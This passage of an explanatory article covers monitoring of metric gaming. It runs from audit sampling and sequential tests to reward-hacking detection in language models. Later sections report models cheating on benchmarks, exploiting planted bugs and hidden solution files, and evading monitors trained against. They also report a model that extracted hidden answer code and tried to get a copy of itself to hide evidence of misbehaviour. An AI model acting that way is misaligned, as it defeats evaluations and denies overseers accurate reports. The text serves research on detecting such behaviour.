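4. A *statistic* summarises the new labels, such as the share solved.
5. A *threshold* determines how low the statistic must fall to raise an alarm.
6. The company agrees on a *response* in advance. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists recalibration, a fallback system, further audits, human review and suspension of a feature.

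Every open ticket is unsolved, so the company can save work by auditing only closed tickets. It then has to multiply the share of closed tickets that the agent solved by the closure rate to get the intended outcome, the share of all tickets solved. An agent that closed 90% of tickets and solved 65% of all tickets would have solved 72% of the tickets it closed, which is below the baseline, although it solved more problems than the old agent.

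The company should also keep a separate baseline for each level of difficulty. If hard tickets rose from 50% to 80% of the total, the old agent's overall solve rate would fall from 63.5% to 58%, even though the agent had not changed.

### How many tickets to audit

If the agent switches to canned replies for everyone, the solved share of closed tickets falls from 76% to 43%. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of catching the fall. With a baseline share *p*₀ and a new share *p*₁, the usual formula for the number of audits is

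*n* = [ (1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.28 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]²

This gives about 16, but the formula is approximate for such small samples. An exact calculation gives 18, with an alarm if the agent solves ten or fewer.

Smaller drops take far more audits to detect. Detecting a fall from 76% to 70% takes about 460 audits if the company knows the baseline precisely. If it has to estimate the baseline from an equally large sample, it needs about 940 audits in each period.

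Labeling errors also increase the number of audits needed. Suppose auditors can see that a ticket stayed closed, and this leads them to count half of the unsolved tickets as solved. The recorded share of solved tickets then falls from 88% to 71% instead of from 76% to 43%, and detecting the fall takes about 45 audits instead of 16.

Companies often use a language model as the auditor, which makes large samples affordable but adds another source of error. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the auditor correctly marks as good 90% of the old agent's good replies and 87% of the new agent's, and rejects 95% of bad replies from both. If the new agent gives good replies 65% of the time, up from 63%, the share of replies the auditor marks as good falls by 0.25 percentage points. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias, so people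 need to label some replies from both agents to measure the auditor's errors.

### Auditing continuously

The sample sizes above apply to a single test at a fixed time. If a company repeats the test after every audit, chance will eventually produce a result low enough to trigger an alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this problem for monitors of a model judge. The judge repeatedly scored 200 replies that people had already labelled, so any change in its average error had to come from the judge and not from the product. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

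A *sequential test* remains valid however often someone checks the results. One version works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The company starts with a stake of 1. After each audit, it multiplies the stake by the probability of that result if the share of solved tickets has fallen to 43%, divided by the probability if the share is still 76%. A solved ticket multiplies the stake by 0.57 and an unsolved one by 2.4. If the agent hasn't changed, the probability that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the agent is already sending everyone canned replies when the test starts, the stake reaches 20 after about 14 audits on average.

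Li compared a more general betting test with the rolling test and with Page–Hinkley, an older method. Li set Page–Hinkley's threshold using streams without a change. Each method had to detect a real switch between two versions of Google's Gemini model.

| Method | False alarms, no change | Version changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling test at the 5% level | 75% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% |
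| Betting test | 3% | 97% |

These figures come from 60 simulated streams of assistant replies. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the betting test detected 83% of the changes and Page–Hinkley detected 40%. The fixed replies reveal changes in the judge, but not errors that arise because a new agent writes differently, as in Schultzberg's example.

A bet that starts long before the failure is slow to detect it. After 100 audits of a healthy agent, the stake is typically below a billionth, and detecting a switch to canned replies would take about 100 more audits. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero. For the support agent, a simple version subtracts 2 for each solved ticket and adds 3 for each unsolved one. The table gives the average number of audits before an alarm, starting from a score of zero.

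| Alarm threshold | No change (false alarm) | Fall to 43% | Fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 112 | 10 | 53 |
| 15 | 517 | 15 | 163 |
| 20 | 2,356 | 21 | 446 |

At ten audits a day, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 cuts false alarms from one every 11 days to one every eight months. It also delays detection of the large fall by about a day and of the small fall by more than a month. Unlike the bet, a CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, so the company chooses how often it can tolerate one.

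The choice of score matters as well as the threshold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the method within a single reply to detect when a language model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations it caught, compared with 31 for a simpler detector that judged each token separately.

### Rolling correlation and the regret gap

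Sahoo and Shenk propose two statistics for comparing the metric with the outcome during training. The *Goodhart Divergence Metric* is their correlation over the most recent *W* cases:

GDM_t = corr(metric, outcome) over the last *W* cases

The *Regret Gap* compares their changes since training began:

RG_t = [M̄(*t*) − M̄(0)] − α[Ȳ(*t*) − Ȳ(0)]

M̄ and Ȳ are smoothed averages of the metric and the outcome. The constant α is their covariance divided by the variance of Ȳ, calculated over the first 10% of training. It estimates how much the metric normally rises when the outcome rises by one unit.

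In the experiment, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward counted citations, legal terms and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
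| Correct, among usable answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length, in words | 107 | 193 |

The model mostly stopped giving answers. Its prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the reward favoured replies longer than the 256-token limit allowed, so the limit may have cut off many replies before they reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk trained the model only once and didn't test it with a higher limit. The 65.7% is based on about 35 answers, too few to show that the model could still do legal reasoning as well as before.

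At the end of training, the Goodhart Divergence Metric was −0.02 and the Regret Gap was 1.10. The first metric, a correlation, had stayed near zero throughout training, so it didn't show when the failure happened. The Regret Gap used the first 10% of training as its example of the normal relationship, but accuracy was already falling then. The outcome score gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so it fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03 while accuracy fell by 43 points. Most of the gap therefore came from the rising reward.

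A rolling correlation has a more basic limitation. It compares each case with the average of its own window, so it can stay positive when the average outcome falls, as it does when the support agent switches to canned replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives another example, in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive before it.

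The Regret Gap uses averages. In the old support logs, solved tickets were 45.5 percentage points more likely to stay closed than unsolved ones, so α is 0.455. After the switch to canned replies, the gap is 10.6 + 0.455 × 23.5, or about 21 points. For the agent that learns to investigate hard tickets better, α is 0.8 and the gap is 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. Both statistics need outcome labels, so they also depend on audits, except in experiments where the answers are already known.

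### Learning from earlier changes

An audit can show that a change did harm, but only after the company has made the change. Schultzberg asks when a company can approve a change based only on its effect on the metric. To do this, the company needs evidence from earlier changes for which it measured both the effect on the metric and, in a randomised experiment, the effect on the outcome. Schultzberg proves that a metric can track the outcome in individual cases without predicting which changes help, and that the reverse is also possible.

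Measurement noise can hide a useful relationship. In a worked example with 200 earlier changes to a support agent, the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, but the noisy estimates give 0.24. After correcting for the noise, the company can approve a change if the metric rises by at least 2.94 points, reject it if the metric falls by at least 3.02, and run an experiment otherwise. This rule decides about 20% of changes without an experiment, and an approved change has at most a 10% chance of failing to help.

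These figures assume that the effects follow a normal distribution with known parameters and that the new change resembles the earlier ones. For example, the results of past improvements to investigations would be a poor guide to the effect of the first canned reply. The company also stops collecting evidence about the rule, because it no longer measures outcomes for the changes it approves. Schultzberg therefore recommends running experiments on a random fraction of those changes.

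The method can also show that a metric is of little use. Schultzberg applied it to 183 headline changes from the website Upworthy, trying to predict clicks from a model's rating of how informative each headline was. The ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks, and the rule sent every change to an experiment.

### Why the outcome can rise before it falls

Regular audits during training may show the outcome improving at first, as in the over-optimisation curves. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why it can then decline. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this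 space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

Suppose the support agent decides on every ticket whether to ask for a log file and whether to add a discouraging last line. Asking for the log file raises closures by 8 points and solutions by 10. Adding the discouraging line raises closures by 6 points and lowers solutions by 5. Each policy is a point in a square, with the frequency of each action as a coordinate. Closures, the metric, rise fastest in the direction (8, 6), and solutions, the true outcome, rise fastest in the direction (10, −5). The angle between these directions is 63°.

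The agent starts by taking neither action, and training moves its policy in the metric's direction until it always asks for the log file and adds the discouraging line 75% of the time. At that point, solutions have risen by 6.25 points. The agent can't ask for the log file any more often, so closures can rise further only if it discourages more customers. When it adds the discouraging line every time, the gain in solutions has shrunk to 5 points.

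If the angle is less than 90°, the outcome improves as long as the policy can move in the metric's direction. Once the policy reaches an edge, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the outcome. In the original choice between canned replies and investigations, the angle is about 170°, so training lowers the outcome from the start.

Karwowski and colleagues use this account to derive a stopping rule. If developers know that the angle is at most θ, they stop as soon as

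(increase in expected metric) / (distance the policy moves) < sin θ × ‖*R*‖

Here ‖*R*‖ is the length of the metric's direction, excluding any part that no policy can affect. In the example, closures rise by 10 points per unit of distance inside the square and by 6 along its edge. With θ = 63°, the limit is 8.9, so training stops at the edge. With θ = 30°, the limit is 5, and training continues because every outcome within 30° of the metric would still improve.

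Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the angle, including many that further training would increase. The protection can fail if developers underestimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward.

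*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which rewarding a useful intermediate step even slightly leads the agent to stay there and never pursue the final goal. A metric that differs only slightly in direction from the goal can therefore cause a severe failure. Instead of stopping training early, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent to do as well as possible under the reward function, among those correlated with the metric, that gives it the lowest score.

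### Auditing the tests behind a score

Audits can also check the scoring. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from public software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests. The intended outcome is a correct solution, but the tests may reject one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

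- 35.5% had tests that required implementation details the task didn't specify.
- 18.8% had tests for features the task didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, and the audit gives no estimate for the other 362. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, since tasks with such tests are easier to pass. Similarly, a support company that audited only reopened tickets would miss the customers who had given up.

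OpenAI also found that some models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

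OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and the flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a judgement before seeing the automated analysis.

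| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Software engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. Adding a random sample of them, without telling reviewers which tasks were flagged, would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed and whether reviewers were too ready to call a flagged task broken.

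The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 66% to 73%, so at least 8 to 14 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some of these passes could be due to lenient tests and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

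## Monitors that work without the true outcome

An audit monitor depends on someone finding out whether each sampled case went well. That can take months, cost more than the task or be impossible, as when an agent gives advice and nobody learns the result. Developers then have to rely on indirect signs of a Goodhart failure. Most research on these signs concerns *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated instead of doing the task as intended.

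### Five indirect signs

| Sign | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among evaluators | Several scores for the same case | Their spread, such as a standard deviation |
| Unfamiliar states | The current situation and the evaluator's training data | A measure of how unusual the situation is |
| Score changes under edits that should not matter | A reply and an edited copy of equal quality | The difference between their scores |
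| Suspicious actions | The log of what the agent did | A flag for each forbidden or unexpected step |
| Written reasoning | The text a model produces before it acts | A verdict on whether the text describes a way to cheat |

Disagreement is informative only if evaluators make different mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains agents with several separate estimates of each action's value and several simulated annotators, and reduces the reward wherever the estimates or the annotators disagree among themselves. In small simulated tasks, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward has an upper limit that rises with disagreement. That assumption fails when all the evaluators make the same mistake. For example, three judges trained on closed tickets would agree that the canned reply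 is excellent. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiments don't show whether disagreement among real people tracks errors in a reward.

Unfamiliar states can be a sign of an extremal Goodhart effect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that superficial features can dominate an evaluator's score for outputs that were rare in its training data. But exploits can also be common. Half of the old support agent's replies were canned, so a monitor for unusual behaviour would miss them and might flag a new, better way to investigate.

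Editing an answer can reveal that its score depends on something irrelevant, such as length. HealthBench scores answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. The adjustment changes the scores to 50.9 and 57.0, which reverses the models' order.

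OpenAI notes that extra length can also add useful information, so a fair test needs edits that add none. Testers have to guess which edits to try, and they need a scorer they can run again on the edited reply. Reopened tickets can't serve as that scorer, because the support company can't find out whether a customer would have reopened the same ticket if the reply had been one sentence longer.

Rules about actions are easy to apply when the forbidden step is clear. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, saw GPT-5.6 Sol extract hidden source code that described a task's expected answer (METR, 2026). Software can flag that kind of access, but it can't flag the support agent's canned reply on the same grounds, because the agent is allowed to send it. Some suspicious actions also have nothing to do with the metric. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 takes unrequested actions more often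 than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Such actions don't necessarily raise a score.

A model's written reasoning sometimes describes an exploit openly. But Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can get the same reward for fabricated reasoning as for a faithful account. The model may also have no plan to describe. For example, an agent that sends canned replies because training reinforced them could write "general advice should help here" before each one.

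### Dating the start of reward hacking

To test a monitor, researchers need examples in which they know when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produce them by adding a known flaw to the reward. In rubric-based training, a model judge scores each reply against written criteria, and this score is the reward. To it they add a bonus whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature:

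reward = judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the reply has the feature, otherwise 0)

The features were particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking emerged in six of the eight training runs. They used the score without the bonus as the reference for quality, although the judge that gave it may have its own biases.

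They dated the start of hacking in five steps:

1. Calculate the average bonus at each training step. Since the bonus is 0.5, an average of 0.10 means that a fifth of replies earned it.
2. Take the replies with a reward of at least 0.99 and calculate the share that a fixed text-matching rule identifies as using the shortcut.
3. Smooth both figures over five training steps.
4. Find the first step at which the average bonus reaches 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the share reaches 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. The twelve combinations give twelve candidate dates.
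5. Use the most frequent date as the *reference onset*, and the range from the earliest to the latest as its interval.

Five authors also rated 120 replies from four of the runs for signs of the shortcut, without seeing the training step or the reward. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average. People can therefore recognise these shortcuts consistently, but the exact onset depends on the thresholds. The interval was four steps wide in one run and 142 in another.

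Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was associated with good replies early in training. On VerInstruct, the odds of a reply containing the rewarded words were 1.09 times as high for good replies as for others, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise, the odds ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. This suggests that training for quality can also spread a shortcut that happens to accompany it, although there were only six runs.

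Wang, Hao and colleagues then built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading the training log and running calculations. It saw the prompts, criteria, replies and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It typically compared early replies with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was, measured how common it was at different steps and narrowed down when it began. Two fixed monitors instead read the model's reasoning and answers in three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and one of them also saw the rewards.

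| Run | Reference onset (interval) | Detection agent | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed | missed |
| HealthBench, friendly closings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed | missed |
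| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed | missed |

The detection agent found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps. The layout run accounted for 82 of those, though the estimate there still fell within the interval. Both fixed monitors missed the hacking in the same three runs. In the first run, both also raised the alarm more than 140 steps before the reference onset, so they may have reacted to something else.

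This isn't strong evidence that written reasoning is uninformative, because the fixed monitors couldn't compare steps or choose what to read, and they processed about a sixteenth as much text as the detection agent. General-purpose coding agents that could search the same log also found the hacking in all six runs, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps. The ability to compare different points in training seems to have mattered more than the detection agent's special design.

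All six test runs contained hacking, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Testing the detection agent on the two other runs, where no hacking emerged, would have been an obvious way to start measuring one. The agent also had the whole log, including the end of training, when the shortcut was most obvious, so its task of dating the failure was easier than noticing one as it begins. It sometimes identified the wrong shortcut. In the run that rewarded friendly closings, it blamed padding with commentary, which could lead a developer to repair the wrong part of the reward.

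The trained models also illustrate how evaluators can share a weakness. After training with the self-praise bonus on VerInstruct, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where another model judge compares replies (10.5 compared with 8.5), so a developer who used Arena-Hard as a second check would have preferred the model that was worse at following instructions. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that hacked replies can also match that judge's preferences.

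### Exploits that a rule can detect

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) test finished models instead of training runs. They place text games inside a simulated file system, plant exploits there and have software flag any agent that uses one, so they don't need a judge to recognise hacking.

| Planted exploit | What triggers the flag | Games | Average hack rate |
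|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden file with the solution | Reading it | 13 | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game's code | Exploiting it | 5 | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 8 | 17.5% |
| A file whose text reaches the opponent | Writing to it | 8 | 3.8% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the bug lets an agent put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each run consisted of three games and counted as a hack if the agent triggered a flag in any of them. The four rates averaged 17.2% over 12 models and 21 games.

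How often a model used one exploit was a poor predictor of how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of its runs and tried to influence the opponent in under 6%. A single hack rate for a model therefore depends heavily on which exploits the testers plant.

Further experiments with up to five models tested what affects the rate of hacking. Most models hacked more as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it, and threatening to replace the model if it lost made little difference. In series of ten word-guessing games, an agent that had hacked once almost always did so again, probably partly because it remembered the earlier games and knew where to find the answer.

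Planted exploits resemble natural ones in some respects. Many real agents can read and write files, and their instructions rarely list every forbidden action. The hidden solution file is also similar to the source code that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted in METR's tests. But the instructions for the games did not forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might open one out of curiosity, and that a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. They argue that most cases look deliberate, because agents repeated their hacks and some acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them.

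A larger difference is that a planted exploit has a clear boundary. An agent either reads the file or doesn't, whereas a real shortcut may be a gradual change in style or an ordinary action used too often. The designer also has to think of the exploit first, and the method assumes that the original environment has no bugs. An agent might recognise the planted file as a test. If developers put a fake "mark as solved" button in the support software, an agent might never press it but still send every customer the canned reply.

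Planted exploits are therefore better for comparing models, or for checking whether a monitor catches known kinds of hacks, than for estimating how often agents hack in normal use.

### Judges that pass failed runs

A language model that judges whether an agent succeeded often has only the log of the run as evidence. Checking the result directly in a live system may be unsafe, for example when the check would require issuing a real refund. The worst error in this situation is a *false pass*, in which the judge accepts a failed run because the agent described it convincingly.

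Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to reduce false passes by basing the judge's criteria on true outcomes. They started with general criteria and showed a language model the runs the judge had got wrong, along with their true outcomes. The model rewrote the criteria, and the researchers kept the version that agreed best with the outcomes of separate runs. They then tested it on new tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, and from WebShop.

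| | General criteria | Grounded criteria |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, τ-bench | 9 of 52 failures (17.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |
| False passes, WebShop | 23 of 47 failures (48.9%) | 22 of 47 (46.8%) |
| Successes correctly passed, τ-bench | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

False passes on τ-bench fell by a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe the result as "about half" as many. The reduction consists of three airline runs. In one, the booking system returned a message that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

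The paper acknowledges that the judge's overall accuracy did not improve significantly (*p* = 0.248), and presents the lower false-pass rate as the real gain. But the two judges disagreed only about those three runs, so the evidence for fewer false passes is just as weak as the evidence for higher accuracy. The judge, a small model with 7 billion parameters, recognised only two of the ten successes under either set of criteria. With the grounded criteria, six of the eight runs it passed had failed.

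The number of false passes also depends on how the judge learns from real results. When Quinn and colleagues kept the general criteria and added four example runs with their true outcomes to the prompt, false passes rose to 17 of 52.

### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if hacking is rare. Suppose 1% of runs are hacks, and a monitor catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest runs. Among 10,000 runs:

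- 100 are hacks, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the monitor flags 495 of them.

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are right, or about 15%. In general, with a share *h* of hacks, a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

P(hack | alarm) = *ch* / (*ch* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Catching every hack would raise the share of flagged cases that are real hacks to only 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. A study that reports only how many hacks a monitor catches therefore omits the false-alarm rate, which matters most when hacks are rare.

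The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common hacks are in the test. If 17% of runs were hacks, as in Roth and colleagues' games, 79% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. A developer who applied that figure to a system with 1% hacks would trust the alarms far too much. For the same reason, if a monitor outputs probabilities, testers need to check that they are calibrated on runs with a realistic share of hacks.

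Monitors that check every step can also flag many honest runs. If each step of an honest run has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of honest 20-step runs will trigger at least one.

Alarms that are right 15% of the time can still be useful. Reviewing all 585 flagged runs would uncover 90 hacks, compared with about six in 585 runs chosen at random. But automatically stopping every flagged run would interrupt 495 honest ones. A second monitor with the same error rates could check the alarms first. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, both would flag 81 of the 100 hacks, and 77% of the runs they both flagged would be hacks. In practice, an honest but unusual run may well set off both. Re-running the suspicious step can help show whether the behaviour recurs.

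### One set of runs, three time horizons

Once a monitor has flagged a run, someone must decide how to count it. METR faced this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

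| How METR counts the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

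Each way of counting a cheating run depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more when tasks are harder, as most models did in Roth and colleagues' games, the remaining runs would also be on easier tasks than average.

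Most readers want to know how often the model would succeed if it couldn't cheat. That is a question about an intervention, and closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks is the most direct way to answer it. The two lower estimates also depend on the detection method, because any successful cheating that METR missed counts as honest success in both.

METR therefore relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, which led it to believe that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

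### When the monitor becomes a target

A monitor's alarm rate is also a metric, and optimising it can cause another Goodhart failure. If developers subtract a penalty from an agent's reward for every alarm, the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer hacking or by hacking in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The table shows both cases for the monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Per 10,000 runs | Before training | Agent stops hacking | Agent evades the monitor |
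|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks caught | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacks missed | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms | 495 | 500 | 495 |
| Total alarms | 585 | 500 | 495 |

The alarm rate falls by almost the same amount in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell success from evasion. Selection can have the same effect without a penalty. If a company trains several versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it favours versions whose hacks the monitor misses. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that when models and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

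The usual response is to keep monitors out of training. METR praises OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, because such training could pressure the model to conceal its intentions. It finds the model's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

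Singha's method instead builds a warning sign into training, by reducing the reward where evaluators disagree. This gives the agent less reason to exploit doubtful rewards, and it worked in the simulations. But it also favours cases where all the evaluators agree and are wrong. Developers can train on one signal and monitor with another, though the two may share weaknesses.

Keeping a monitor out of the reward doesn't completely remove the pressure to evade it. Developers who see an alarm will change the reward, retrain the agent or choose another version, and they will usually stop when the alarms stop. They therefore also need to audit a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag, even if checking the true outcome is too expensive to do often. In the example, about 0.1% of these runs are hacks before training, rising to about 1% if the agent has learned to evade the monitor.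 Suppose the company audits 300 of them and treats two or more hacks as evidence of evasion. It would detect evasion about 82% of the time, and would have a 4% chance of a false alarm if the monitor still worked as before.
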